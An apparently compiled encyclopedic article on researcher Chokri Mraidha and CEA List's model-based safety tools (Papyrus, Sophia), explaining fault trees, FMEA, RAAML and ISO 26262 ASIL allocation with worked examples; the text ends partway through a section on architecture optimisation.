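# Chokri Mraidha and model-based safety analysis with Papyrus and Sophia

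## Who Chokri Mraidha is, and what Papyrus and safety analysis do

Chokri Mraidha is a researcher at CEA List, a public research institute within the CEA, France's atomic and alternative energies commission. Mraidha works on model-based systems engineering (MBSE), in which engineers design a system around one shared formal model instead of separate documents. Since about 2021, many of Mraidha's papers have dealt with the safety of systems that contain trained neural networks. Mraidha helped develop Papyrus, CEA List's open-source tool for building MBSE models. Others at the institute created Sophia, which runs on Papyrus and began as a safety modelling language before becoming an analysis framework.

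An online computer-science bibliography lists at least 63 papers from 2003 to 2025 under the entry *Chokri Mraidha*. The early ones concern real-time systems, in which a correct answer that arrives late is a failure. Much of the work up to 2014 is on schedulability analysis, which checks whether a design that exists only as a model can meet its deadlines, given its tasks, the processors and the time each task needs. The first automotive papers appear in 2011 and cover AUTOSAR, the industry's standard for vehicle software architecture. Later ones cover EAST-ADL, a language for describing automotive electronic architectures. The years 2010 to 2014 account for 23 of the 63 papers. For this period, the entry *Chokri Mraidha* in dblp, another bibliography, shows a steady group of co-authors, including Asma Mehiaoui, Ernest Wozniak and Sara Tucci Piergiovanni.

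Twenty papers date from 2021 or later. A review of ways to keep a human in the loop while a deep-learning system trains came out in 2021, followed by papers on hazard identification and on choosing training data. The co-authors also changed, with dblp listing Guillaume Ollier, Morayo Adedjouma and Prajit Rajendran on papers from 2023. Scheduling papers continued until 2020, however, and the later papers also cover nuclear reactor control and the security of medical devices. Because these papers have several authors, opinions in them cannot safely be attributed to Mraidha alone.

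*Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues, 2025), the most recent paper in the list, is about the reliability of compressed image-and-text models. It gives Mraidha's affiliation as Université Paris-Saclay, CEA, List, at Palaiseau near Paris, but no job title. Mraidha's laboratory within CEA List is less clear. Adedjouma's course slides, *Supporting Safety Assessment of Autonomous Systems with Papyrus for Robotics* (2023), place two of Mraidha's co-authors, Ollier and Fabio Arnez, in a unit abbreviated LSEA, but mention Mraidha only in a citation.

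### Papyrus, SysML and profiles

Engineers long specified complex systems in text documents, and many still do. In *Model-Driven Architectural Framework towards Safe and Secure Nuclear Power Reactors*, Ouni, Aussagues, Mraidha and colleagues (2021) write that this causes problems with project management, collaboration, compliance with standards, and traceability, the ability to follow a requirement to the part that meets it and back.

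A model addresses some of this by storing each thing once. If a pump appears in three diagrams made in a drawing program, someone has to correct all three when the pump changes. In a modelling tool, the diagrams are views of a single stored pump, so it only has to be changed once. According to CEA List's *Papyrus, open-source model-based system engineering platform*, engineers using Papyrus start from specifications in ordinary language and build a set of coherent views of the system. Extensions to Papyrus then simulate the model, run safety analyses on it, or generate documents and program code in C, C++ and Java. Since 2026, the desktop version has had a web-based companion that lets several people edit one model at the same time. Papyrus's industrial uses include a tool for SNCF Réseau, the operator of France's rail network, that automatically fills in the model of a signal box from the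 signalling principles and a set of parameters.

Papyrus builds on the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard graphical language from software engineering. SysML adapts UML to whole systems, including hardware. The basic unit of SysML is the block, which can represent a sensor, a program or an entire train. A SysML model contains blocks and the connections between them, their behaviour, the requirements they must satisfy, and constraints such as a maximum weight or delay. Biggs, Armonas and colleagues (2019) judge SysML a good foundation for requirements and architecture, but find that it has no constructs for safety and reliability information. For example, a block can record a valve's inlet, outlet and weight, but standard SysML has no agreed way to record that the valve can jam shut or what would happen if it did.

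A profile fills such a gap with extra labels, called stereotypes, and rules for their use. Each stereotype adds fields to an existing kind of UML element. For instance, an engineer who marks an element as a hazard can then fill in a severity. Ouni and colleagues used a profile to make a language for the instrumentation and control of nuclear reactors. They first wrote a metamodel, a catalogue of the concepts in the field and the relations between them, and then turned those concepts into stereotypes with their own graphical symbols and editors in Papyrus. They chose a profile over a language built from scratch because commercial and open-source UML tools can already handle profiles.

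Cancila, Terrier and colleagues (2009) weighed the same choice in *SOPHIA*, the paper that introduced the Sophia language. They saw independence from UML and SysML as an advantage of a free-standing safety language. But the safety and design models would then use unrelated formalisms, which would make it hard, especially for tool builders, to trace safety information to the part it concerns. They decided to define the safety concepts independently first and then implement them as a UML profile, so that an engineer can apply SysML and Sophia to one model in one tool.

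In June 2009 Agnès Lanusse, Yann Tanguy, Huascar Espinoza, Mraidha and five others presented a four-page paper, *Papyrus UML: an open source toolset for MDA*, at a European conference on model-driven architecture. (The list of 63 papers has no entries for 2009, so the true total is higher.) The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts Papyrus, also lists Mraidha among the project's former committers, who had the right to change its code.

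### Hazard analysis, fault trees and FMEA

Three kinds of safety analysis recur in this work, and a simple pressure vessel system can illustrate all of them. The system has a sensor that measures the pressure, a computer that reads the sensor, and a valve that opens on the computer's command to release pressure.

Hazard analysis comes first. Engineers look for system behaviour that could lead to harm and rate the risk. Cancila and colleagues, following a railway industry definition, call a hazard "an event observable at the system boundary" that could lead to an accident, alone or combined with outside factors. For the vessel, the hazard is pressure above the limit with the valve shut, and the accident would be a burst that injures someone nearby. Engineers commonly rate the risk by combining the accident's severity with its expected frequency. In the railway table that Cancila and colleagues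 reproduce, an accident of "critical" severity poses a negligible risk if its frequency falls in the lowest class, and an intolerable one if it happens often.

A fault tree takes one unwanted event and works backward to its causes. At the top stands "the valve stays shut under high pressure". Three things can bring that about: the sensor reads too low (S), the computer sends no command (C), or the valve jams shut (V). Any one of them is enough, so an OR gate joins them, and the tree amounts to a short logical formula:

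top event = S or C or V

A cut set is any combination of failures that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any one of its failures leaves a combination that no longer causes the event. The vessel has three minimal cut sets, {S}, {C} and {V}. Each contains only one failure, so a single failure anywhere in the chain defeats the protection.

Now add a second sensor and program the computer to open the valve if either one reads high. Both sensors must read low before the protection fails, so an AND gate appears in the tree:

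top event = (S1 and S2) or C or V

The minimal cut sets become {S1, S2}, {C} and {V}. The combination {S1, C} would also cause the event, but it is not minimal, because C alone is enough. If, for example, each component has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a year, and the failures are independent, the original design fails with a probability of about 0.003. The second sensor reduces that to about 0.002. A third sensor would reduce it very little further, because the computer and the valve account for nearly all of the remaining risk.

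Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, runs the other way. It starts from each component, asks how that component can fail, and follows every failure forward to its effects. The result is a table. For the vessel with one sensor it might begin like this:

| Component | Failure | Immediate effect | Effect on the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Reads too low | Computer registers normal pressure | Valve stays shut; vessel may burst |
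| Sensor | Reads too high | Computer sends an open command | Pressure lost; process stops |
| Computer | Freezes | No command to the valve | Valve stays shut; vessel may burst |
| Valve | Jams shut | Command has no effect | Vessel may burst |
| Valve | Jams open | Pressure escapes all the time | Process cannot run |

Two rows in this table are missing from the fault tree because a sensor that reads too high and a valve that jams open do not cause the burst, which is where the tree starts. The table, however, takes failures one at a time. In the two-sensor design, it would rate the loss of either sensor as harmless without showing that losing both is harmful. This is why engineers tend to use both methods. Adedjouma presents them as successive steps in Papyrus for Robotics, a version of the tool for robot design. A hazard analysis first computes a risk index for each hazard, and an FMEA then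 completes it. Finally, a fault tree shows how failures combine and spread through the architecture.

### Why a separate analysis goes out of date

Suppose a designer later powers both pressure sensors from one supply to save a cable, and the computer treats a dead sensor as normal pressure. This changes only one line in the drawing, but it adds a minimal cut set to the fault tree that contains only the power supply. If the supply also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the total goes back up to about 0.003, and the benefit of the second sensor is lost. A safety engineer who keeps the fault tree in a separate file, based on last month's design, will still report 0.002.

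Real systems have hundreds or thousands of parts, and such changes are constant. In *Panagiotis (Pete) Manolios*, a page of research summaries, Manolios writes that safety engineers in aircraft electronics construct fault trees for the whole system directly. Small changes to an architecture can change these trees significantly, which makes comparing several candidate designs very expensive. Two French technology institutes, IRT Saint Exupéry and IRT SystemX, explain in their slides that actual projects go through repeated iterations rather than the single top-down pass described in textbooks, and that it is too risky to delay the safety analysis until the architecture is final.

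Doing the analysis by hand makes this worse. In *Model-based system engineering for safety analysis of complex systems*, a 2012 workshop paper, Yakymets, Jaber and Lanusse reported that engineers still did fault trees and FMEA mostly by hand, at high cost, with a high probability of errors and without strong links to the design work. *A modelling framework for model based risk analysis* adds that mismatches are hard to spot because text and drawings have no explicit semantics, so nobody can easily assess whether two documents agree. Most of these complaints come from people who were building the replacement and had good reason to stress the faults of the old method, but the pressure vessel example still shows how the problem arises.

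Their proposed remedy is to tie the analysis to the design model. Cancila and colleagues distinguish two ways to do this. Safety engineers and designers can share one model and look at it through different views, or they can keep two models with formally defined relations between them. In either case, a program can redo part of the analysis after each change. In the Eclipse Foundation's open-source *Eclipse Safety Framework*, which takes a similar approach, safety work runs in parallel with design, and annotations on the shared architecture describe how parts can malfunction. The project never left incubation, and its last listed release dates from January 2017. A shared model ensures only that the analysis agrees with the model. If nobody adds the new power supply to the model, or nobody records that it can fail, the generated tree will also be wrong.

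### Who made Sophia

Sophia is CEA List's version of this remedy, and the name refers to both a language from 2009 and a framework from 2014. Daniela Cancila, François Terrier, Fabien Belmonte, Hubert Dubois, Huascar Espinoza, Sébastien Gérard and Arnaud Cuccuru created the language. Belmonte worked at the train manufacturer Alstom and the other six at CEA List, and they took the language's safety concepts from Alstom's own account of the railway field. The framework is a set of tools that run analyses on a model. It comes from a paper by Nataliya Yakymets, Munoz Julho and Lanusse at Lambda-Mu, a French congress on risk management.

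Mraidha is an author of neither. He is also not an author of *Model-based System Engineering for Fault Tree Generation and Analysis*, a related CEA List paper in which Yakymets, Jaber and Lanusse describe how to generate fault trees from SysML models. *Model-Driven Multi-Level Safety Analysis of Critical Systems*, another CEA List paper on the framework, applies it to a transport case and does not appear in Mraidha's list of publications. No title in that list contains the word "Sophia".

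Mraidha is connected to Sophia through Papyrus and through colleagues. Four of Sophia's seven authors (Terrier, Dubois, Espinoza and Gérard) had co-written the Papyrus UML paper with Mraidha four months earlier. Lanusse, that paper's first author, later co-wrote the 2014 framework. Espinoza and Mraidha also co-wrote a 2023 paper about machine learning. Mraidha may have contributed informally to Sophia, since author lists don't show who advised on a design or reviewed it. Mraidha's documented contributions are to Papyrus, the platform Sophia runs on, and to separate papers on the safety of cars and of learned components.

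## Generating fault trees and FMEA tables from a system model

Cancila and colleagues designed the original Sophia language for the step in which railway engineers decide how rare an accident must be before they can accept the risk. This step comes before fault tree generation, which the original language did not perform. Engineers call the limit the tolerable accident rate and express it in events per hour. In 2009 they typically worked it out by hand from predefined tables. It determined the tolerable rate of the underlying hazard, which determined the safety integrity level of each function, on a scale from 0 to 4. A level 4 function could require duplicate hardware, and European railway standards recommended a mathematical proof of its safety properties.

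### Accidents as part of the model

Sophia groups its safety concepts into accidents, the barriers that mitigate them, and regions that stop errors from spreading. Cancila and colleagues describe only the first group in detail. A hazard can lead to an "accident case", an unintended event such as a head-on collision between trains. Each accident case has an identifier, a type from a fixed list, a tolerable rate, and consequences whose severity the engineer rates as catastrophic, critical, marginal or insignificant.

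A program then uses two tables to derive the tolerable rate from the severity. If the engineer picks "critical", the program searches the critical column of a risk table for the cell that marks the threshold between tolerable and undesirable risk, and finds it in the row for "remote" frequency. The second table defines "remote" as between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour. The program returns the lower figure, about one accident in 11,400 years of continuous operation. An engineer can override this rate in exceptional cases, but has to justify the difference.

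Engineers attach these concepts to a SysML model as stereotypes. The lookup also requires the model to have a precise notation for ranges and table rows, which Sophia takes from MARTE, a UML profile for real-time and embedded systems. MARTE's value language can express a frequency band as an interval and a table row as a set of typed values. MARTE also supplies timing properties, which SysML lacked.

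The railway setting explains much of this design. Alstom had chosen SysML because it was a recognized standard, and each territory's authorities usually supplied the risk tables. Cancila and colleagues also objected that earlier UML safety profiles generated a fault tree from a finished design and left engineers to study the tree and correct the design by hand. They wanted safety targets to spread through the model from the start, but their paper demonstrates this only for the tolerable accident rate. They were still testing the approach on industrial cases and had yet to analyze mathematically whether the targets spread correctly.

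### From annotated model to fault tree

By 2012 CEA List had made Sophia the hazard analysis stage of a longer process. Slides by Yakymets and colleagues show two converters for the later stages that turn SysML models into input for existing analysis programs. Their 2013 paper describes the fault tree part step by step. The toolset in that paper is called SMF-FTA, but it has the same main functions as the Sophia framework of 2014 and 2015. Both run safety analyses automatically, connect to formal tools and display the results in the modelling environment.

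In the 2013 workflow of Yakymets and colleagues, the engineer first draws the system's blocks and connections in Papyrus. Next come the failures. For every output of every block, the engineer writes a logical expression for the internal failures or bad inputs that would make that output wrong. For the computer in the pressure vessel with one sensor, it might be:

no open command = computer frozen or pressure reading too low

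This expression covers only the computer. The valve has its own expression, and the model's connections link the two, so the engineer never has to write out the whole chain. The engineer then names the feared event, here "the valve stays shut under high pressure".

A converter translates the annotated model into AltaRica, a formal language for describing how a system behaves when its parts fail. Each block becomes a node and each port becomes a flow into or out of it. Each failure mode becomes a state that starts as false and turns true when the failure happens. A program called ARC then searches for all the minimal cut sets of the feared event.

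The toolset builds the fault tree from the cut sets, the reverse of what engineers do when they draw a tree by hand. It joins the failures in each cut set with an AND gate, then joins all the AND gates with one OR gate under the top event. The resulting tree has the right combinations of failures but doesn't show how a failure spreads from part to part. Another program, XFTA, calculates the probability of the top event for different mission times and how much each failure contributes to it.

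A program can generate an FMEA table from the same annotations by switching on one failure at a time and recording its effects as a row. In 2012 the CEA List team still listed this as further work. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (Shefa and Topcu, 2025) describes a generator from another group that converts SysML diagrams to AltaRica, simulates the failures and produces the table without human help. Other programs it reviews produce only a preliminary table, which safety engineers correct and complete.

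Finally, the results go back to the designer. The 2013 toolset can draw the fault tree inside the SysML editor. Vallée, Vié and colleagues went further in *Toward Better Integration of Functional and Dysfunctional Models* (2014) with Safety Architect, a separate tool that also works with Papyrus. It displays the critical paths from component failures to the feared event on the system model. Yakymets also co-authored that paper.

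The 2013 paper's case study is a train detector, which Yakymets and colleagues took from a 1997 paper on fault trees. When a section of track is empty, a generator energizes a relay, and the relay closes the contacts in the green light's circuit. When a train arrives, its axle short-circuits the track, the relay releases and the light turns red. The top event was "the green light is off when a train is not present". The tools found five causes, each sufficient on its own: a failure of the generator, the train axle element, the relay, the contacts or the green light. They calculated the top event's probability as 2.63 × 10⁻³.

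This shows little more than that the tool chain runs from end to end. An engineer could draw five causes under an OR gate in a few minutes, and the paper does not compare the result, or the time it took, with a manual analysis. The top event is also the less dangerous way for the detector to fail, since a false red only stops trains, while a false green could cause a collision. Most importantly, every cut set contains a single failure, so the example doesn't test redundancy, where the number of failure combinations grows and people are most likely to miss one. *Model-Driven Safety Assessment of Robotic Systems* also applies the approach to robots, using a specialized language called RobotML.

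### What a generated tree can miss

A made-up design with redundancy shows where the limits of automation lie. Two channels protect a machine, and either one is enough. Each channel has a sensor (S1 or S2) and a computer (C1 or C2), and each of these four parts fails with a probability of 10⁻⁴ over some period. Both channels run on one power supply (P), which fails with a probability of 10⁻⁶. Protection is lost when both channels are down:

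top event = ((S1 or C1) and (S2 or C2)) or P

If the failures are independent, the five minimal cut sets have these probabilities:

| Minimal cut set | Probability |
|---|---|
| {P} | 10⁻⁶ |
| {S1, S2} | 10⁻⁸ |
| {S1, C2} | 10⁻⁸ |
| {C1, S2} | 10⁻⁸ |
| {C1, C2} | 10⁻⁸ |

For failures this rare, the sum of the rows is very close to the total, 1.04 × 10⁻⁶. The power supply accounts for 96% of it.

If the modeller forgets to include the supply, the tool finds only the other four cut sets and reports 4 × 10⁻⁸, which is 26 times too low. Running it again gives the same wrong answer. The error also distorts decisions about what to improve. Sensors that are ten times as reliable would cut the reported figure by more than two-thirds, to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, but would lower the true figure only from 1.04 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.01 × 10⁻⁶.

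If the converter has no bugs, the tree contains every minimal combination of failures that the annotations imply, but, as with the pressure vessel, it can only be as complete as the model. A simple check for blocks without annotations could catch a supply that is in the model but has no failure attached to it. If the supply is missing from the model, someone has to compare the model with the real wiring.

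Wrong propagation rules can be even harder to spot. Suppose the model includes the supply, but the engineer forgets to write that a bad sensor reading makes the computer's output wrong. Both sensors disappear from the tree, but the total falls only to 1.01 × 10⁻⁶, a change that could easily go unnoticed. The translation into AltaRica makes such gaps easy to overlook because it defines a block's correct behaviour as the logical opposite of its failure expression, so any cause the engineer leaves out counts as normal operation.

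The developers address this by keeping each rule small. Yakymets and colleagues have engineers describe one block at a time, so that nobody has to predict how the whole system will behave. Manolios likewise has engineers define faults and how they spread only for components, and leaves the system-level analysis to a program. A short rule about one part is easier to review than a tree for a whole aircraft, but a reviewer still has to know how the part fails. Simulation offers a more independent check. The robotics project RobMoSys describes work in which engineers complete an FMEA in Papyrus for Robotics and then inject the failures into a virtual robot. If the robot's behavior differs from the effects listed in the table, either the table or the simulation is wrong.

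Common causes are a separate problem because they can make redundancy ineffective even when the model includes every part. The 10⁻⁸ for {S1, S2} comes from multiplying 10⁻⁴ by 10⁻⁴, which is only valid if the sensors fail independently. Two sensors from one production batch might share a defect. If 1% of sensor failures affect both at once, that adds 10⁻⁶ and nearly doubles the total. Independence is even harder to justify when both channels rely on neural networks with similar training data. XFTA can analyse common causes, but an engineer first has to identify which failures might share one.

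An engineer has to write an expression for each output that can go wrong, and a large system has thousands of outputs. Yakymets and colleagues acknowledge that writing models directly in a formal language such as AltaRica takes safety engineers time, which is why their toolset starts from SysML. Reuse could reduce the work further, since a company can keep its analysis of a valve in a library and apply it to the next design. *Model-Driven Multi-Level Safety Analysis of Critical Systems* lists shorter analysis time among the Sophia framework's aims. That is plausible for a design that changes often, because the annotations carry over from one version to the next. For a small design analysed only once, drawing the tree by hand may well be quicker.

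### Mraidha's reactor paper

In a 2021 paper on nuclear reactors, Ouni, Mraidha and colleagues describe ICML, a language built on Papyrus. ICML covers the architecture, the first step of the workflow above, in far more detail than the train detector example does. The paper does not use Sophia or generate fault trees or FMEA tables.

The case study is the protection system of the HTR-10, a 10-megawatt experimental gas-cooled reactor in China. Three redundant channels monitor the reactor, and a hard-wired vote triggers protection when two of the three agree. Within each channel, two processors monitor different groups of measurements, so that each type of accident should show up in both. The model contains eight systems, five kinds of circuit board, four kinds of rack and four kinds of cabinet. Each safety function has a safety category and can have a required response time.

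The tool keeps these levels consistent. When an engineer assigns functions to a system or equipment to a channel, the tool updates the related lists and safety attributes, and it checks the names of inputs and outputs against a set of rules. Ouni and colleagues say this reduces design time and cost, but they give no measurements.

The model would still be a good starting point for a safety analysis because it records which functions run on which equipment. A fault tree generator needs that information to identify when two supposedly independent functions share a cabinet. However, the model does not describe how the boards, the cabinets or the vote itself could fail. Ouni and colleagues list simulation of the models and better synchronization between levels as future work, so the paper is evidence of Mraidha's work on architecture modelling rather than on automatic safety analysis.

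### RAAML and the search for a standard

Sophia, Safety Architect and many commercial tools each developed their own way to add failures to a model, which makes it hard to move an annotated model between them. In 2017 the Object Management Group (OMG), the industry consortium behind UML and SysML, called for proposals for a common safety and reliability profile, which became the Risk Analysis and Assessment Modeling Language (RAAML). *OMG standard for integrating safety and reliability analysis into MBSE* (Biggs, Armonas and colleagues, 2019) reports progress on the profile, which was meant to stop the industry from designing the same support again for every tool. Yakymets, who worked on both Sophia and RAAML, was one of the paper's six authors and represented CEA List. The paper does not cite Sophia, however, so it's unclear how much one influenced the other.

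RAAML's basic concept is the "situation", meaning a system in a certain state at a certain place and time. Causes, failures and effects are all situations. An engineer can therefore define "sensor reads too low" once, then use it in an FMEA row and as an event in a fault tree. RAAML also includes formulas, such as the one that multiplies an FMEA's severity, occurrence and detectability scores to get a risk priority number. Biggs and colleagues ran this calculation in an unmodified commercial SysML tool.

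The fault tree package has formulas for the probability at each gate, but none for finding minimal cut sets. In 2021 the safety engineer Phil Williams objected to this in comments in OMG's *Risk Analysis and Assessment Modeling Language (RAAML) 1.1 RTF*, a log of proposed changes. Williams argued that cut sets matter far more than probabilities, especially early in a project, when nobody knows the failure rates yet, and called the probability results "misleading at best" because they ignore dependence between failures. OMG made no change, on the grounds that RAAML provides the data structures and tool vendors should provide the calculation.

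That division is reasonable, and CEA List's toolset has a similar one, with SysML for the model and ARC for the cut sets. But Williams is right that engineers need the cut sets first. In the two-channel design, the cut set {P} shows that the power supply is a single point of failure before anyone has estimated how likely it is to fail. A tool that implements only RAAML's own formulas would not list that cut set.

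Biggs and colleagues expected the standard to be published in early 2020, but version 1.0 did not appear until April 2023. According to OMG's *Risk Analysis and Assessment Modeling Language* (2026), version 1.1 followed in December 2025 and is the current formal version. A beta of version 1.2 came out in September 2026 and includes functional hazard assessment, which starts from what a system is supposed to do rather than from its parts. CEA is among the contributors, along with Airbus, Boeing, Ford and NASA.

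The published standard is not yet common practice. In a review that went online in November 2025, Shefa and Topcu found "no universally established framework or standard" for combining safety analysis with MBSE. They sorted existing approaches into four kinds: converting the design model for a separate safety tool, writing custom programs, using built-in packages such as OMG's, and entering failures by hand in ordinary SysML diagrams. CEA List's 2013 workflow relies mostly on conversion, which Shefa and Topcu warn can lose information. Keeping all the safety data in the design model avoids that loss but can make the model crowded and hard to read. They also found that people still have to check the results in every approach, even when a program generates the table automatically.

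The review covers FMEA and two methods based on system functions, so it is weaker evidence about fault trees. Shefa and Topcu wrote that OMG had no package for functional hazard analysis, which is now out of date. They also suggested that the text-based format of SysML's second version could help with standardization. OMG released that version in 2025, according to the Office of Systems Engineering & Architecture's *Systems Modeling Language Version 2 Transition Guidance* (2026), a US defence document. The new SysML no longer builds on UML, but RAAML's files are still UML profiles and libraries, so OMG will probably have to rework them before engineers can use RAAML with it.

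## Setting safety targets and choosing an architecture for a car

A fault tree shows how a system can fail, but engineers still have to decide how safe each part must be and which of many possible architectures to build. For cars, safety targets come from ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A (least strict) to D (strictest), rather than the tolerable accident rates in Sophia's railway tables. The level determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check the parts involved.

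Mraidha's automotive safety papers are mostly about choosing an architecture. They overlap with MAENAD, a European research project on electric vehicles in the early 2010s, whose members included CEA List, Volvo, Fiat's research centre and the University of Hull.

### From a malfunction to an ASIL

The MAENAD report *Analysis and Synthesis Concepts Supporting Engineering Scenarios* (Walker, Torchiaro and colleagues, 2012) describes the steps that a model has to support. Engineers first define the system under analysis, called the "item", including its functions, interfaces and boundary. They then list how each function can go wrong. It might activate when it isn't wanted, fail to activate, act too weakly or too late, or switch off at the wrong moment.

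A malfunction becomes a hazardous event when engineers combine it with a driving situation. Sudden full braking in an empty car park and sudden full braking on a motorway with a lorry close behind are different hazardous events. Each one gets three ratings:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or death).
- Exposure runs from E1 to E4 and expresses how likely the car is to be in that situation.
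- Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C3 means that the people involved could hardly avoid the harm, if at all.

A table in the standard converts the ratings into an ASIL. This is the part for severity S3:

| | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | QM | QM | A | B |
| C2 | QM | A | B | C |
| C3 | A | B | C | D |

The ASIL depends on the sum of the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything less gives QM (quality management), which means that no specific safety requirements apply. Changing any one rating by a single class can therefore change the ASIL. For example, if a team rates unintended full braking in fast traffic as S3, E4 and C3, the result is ASIL D, but lowering the exposure to E3 gives ASIL C.

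The ratings involve a lot of judgement. Exposure depends on how narrowly the team describes the situation, since motorway driving is common but motorway driving in heavy rain with a lorry close behind is much rarer. A team could therefore lower the exposure ratings by splitting one broad situation into several narrow ones, without changing the total risk. Controllability is easier to check. Walker and colleagues recommend road tests and fault injection, in which engineers deliberately cause a failure and observe the result.

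*Model-based Development of Safety-critical Functions and ISO 26262 Work Products* (2017) gives an example in which an electric motor delivers the wrong torque and the car loses traction in a "boundary dynamic situation", such as a bend. The paper rates this event S3, E4 and C3, which gives ASIL D. The E4 rating is open to disagreement. Drivers take bends all the time, which supports it, but they seldom take them close to the limit of grip. A team that counted only bends taken near that limit could defend E3 or lower.

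Each hazardous event with an ASIL needs a safety goal, which inherits that ASIL. If possible, it also needs a safe state that the car can enter when something goes wrong. In the motor example, the goal is to prevent faulty torque in such situations, and in the safe state the motor produces no torque and the car rolls freely. Engineers then derive functional safety requirements, such as detecting a wrong speed reading, and refine them into technical requirements for particular hardware and software. Each requirement inherits the ASIL of the goal or requirement it comes from. For random hardware failures, the standard also suggests target rates of below 10⁻⁸ per hour for ASIL D and below 10⁻⁷ per hour for both B and C.

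### Splitting ASIL D between two elements

Developing everything to ASIL D is expensive, so ISO 26262 lets engineers divide a requirement between independent elements. Suppose a brake controller can request full braking, but a separate monitor blocks the request unless its own sensors confirm an emergency. Unintended full braking then requires both a false request from the controller and a false confirmation from the monitor.

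The standard permits three ways to split ASIL D: B and B, C and A, or D and QM. Engineers write the first as B(D) and B(D) to record the original level. The rule is easy to remember if QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, because each pair must add up to at least 4.

The split is valid only if the two elements are independent, meaning that a failure in one cannot spread to the other and no common cause can make both fail. If the controller and the monitor share a radar, one false echo could cause the controller to request full braking and the monitor to confirm it. The radar could then cause the hazardous event on its own, so it would need ASIL D. Two copies of the same program on separate processors may not be independent either, because they contain the same bugs.

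Most components contribute to more than one hazard, which complicates the split. In an example by Walker and colleagues, a system loses an output only if elements X and Y both fail, and this hazard is rated ASIL D. On its own, the hazard allows five pairs of levels for X and Y, from QM and D to D and QM. However, either element can also cause an unwanted output, which is rated ASIL A, so neither can be QM. Y alone can also cause the loss of another output, which is rated ASIL C. The only pair that meets all these constraints without exceeding them is A for X and C for Y.

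Real systems have too many combinations to work out by hand. With five possible levels for each failure, a cut set of two failures has 25 assignments and a cut set of three has 125, before anyone considers how the cut sets overlap. The MAENAD algorithm starts with the cut sets that contain a single failure, because these leave no choice. It then tries the possible splits for the larger cut sets and discards any allocation that is stricter than another valid one. This usually produces a long list of valid allocations, and engineers still have to decide which one is cheapest to build.

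### EAST-ADL's error model and HiP-HOPS

EAST-ADL describes a car's electronics at four levels of detail, and the steps of ISO 26262 correspond to these levels. *Language Concepts Supporting Engineering Scenarios* (Sandberg, Parker and colleagues, 2011) places hazards and safety goals at the vehicle level, which describes what the car does for its users. Functional safety requirements belong to the analysis level, which divides this behaviour into abstract functions. Technical requirements belong to the design level, where engineers assign functions to hardware. The last level, implementation, uses AUTOSAR.

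EAST-ADL keeps an error model separate from this normal, or "nominal", architecture. Sharvia, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2014) describe the error model's structure in *Enhancing the EAST-ADL Error Model with HiP-HOPS Semantics*. A brake controller in the nominal model has an input for the pedal position and an output for the braking command. Its counterpart in the error model has an input for faults in the pedal reading and an output for failures of the command, such as a missing command ("omission") or an unwanted one ("commission"). The counterpart also lists the controller's internal faults and the logic that connects them to the output. Links in the error model carry failures from one component to the next, and engineers can trace each error port back to the matching port in the nominal architecture.

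EAST-ADL records this information but cannot analyse it. HiP-HOPS (Hierarchically Performed Hazard Origin and Propagation Studies), a tool from the University of Hull, performs the analysis. A translator converts each EAST-ADL error model into a HiP-HOPS component, with its ports, connections and basic failures. As in CEA List's toolset, each output failure has its own local expression.

HiP-HOPS joins these expressions into fault trees for the whole system and calculates the minimal cut sets. Its trees therefore show how a failure spreads from part to part, which CEA List's generated trees do not. HiP-HOPS can also include the effect of a failed processor on the software that runs on it. Besides the usual effects of single failures, its FMEA table shows what each failure can cause in combination with others.

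Keeping two models leaves the nominal architecture uncluttered, but engineers must update both when the design changes. *Model-based Development of Safety-critical Functions and ISO 26262 Work Products* criticizes EAST-ADL for having no direct relation between its system and safety models. The traceable ports that Sharvia and colleagues describe partly address this criticism, because they connect a failure to the component where it occurs. The 2017 paper also adds fields for each function's safety goal and ASIL, so that an assessor can quickly check whether the two levels match.

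Papyrus was one of the tools for drawing EAST-ADL models. In December 2011, according to Sandberg and colleagues, its link to HiP-HOPS could not yet export hazards or ASILs, and the project had no general way to store analysis results back in the model. In *Case study analysis and safety assessment* (2013), Cerchio, Chen and colleagues set out to evaluate functions including ASIL allocation with HiP-HOPS. Sophia has no documented role in this tool chain or in Mraidha's papers on replication and optimisation.

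### Replicating software in AUTOSAR

Running extra copies of important software can make a car more tolerant of failures, but the copies take processor time and can make the system miss its deadlines. Tucci-Piergiovanni, Mraidha and colleagues (2011) address this problem in *A UML Model-Based Approach for Replication Assessment of AUTOSAR Safety-Critical Applications*. They extended AUTOSAR's catalogue of concepts with a UML profile so that engineers can test a replication plan on a model.

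The engineer specifies the plan in a "replication view". It records which application components to copy, where to place the copies, which types of fault they must tolerate, and the style of replication. In active replication, for instance, all copies run at once, while in passive replication a backup takes over when the main copy fails. The type of fault affects the number of copies needed. Two may be enough if a copy might stop, but if a copy might produce a wrong answer, the system needs a third to settle the disagreement.

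A separate "timing view" specifies how quickly the system must respond. The method combines the two views and analyzes the schedulability of both the application's tasks and the tasks that replication adds.

Those added tasks can make a plan unworkable. Suppose a braking task needs 4 milliseconds of processor time every 10 milliseconds, and its processor spends another 3 on other work. A copy on the same processor would bring the total to 11, more than the 10 available, and a processor failure would stop both copies anyway. A second processor has 5 milliseconds of existing work, so the copy would bring its total to 9. But if a task that compares the two results needs another 2 milliseconds there, the total is again 11, and an analysis that counted only the copies would miss the overload.

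Tucci-Piergiovanni and colleagues applied the method to an automotive case study to show that it is usable. The method predicts whether a replicated design can meet its deadlines, but meeting them does not by itself make the design safe. Identical copies can protect against a broken processor, but not against a programming error they all share. The timing prediction also depends on the execution times that engineers enter, which are estimates early in a project.

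### Searching for a better architecture

Replication is one of many choices that affect safety, timing and cost together. In *Automatic optimisation of system architectures using EAST-ADL* (2013), Walker, Reiser and colleagues, with Mraidha as the sixth of nine authors, write that engineers often still evaluate such choices by hand. They present a method that automatically searches possible architectures and evaluates them for dependability, timing and cost.

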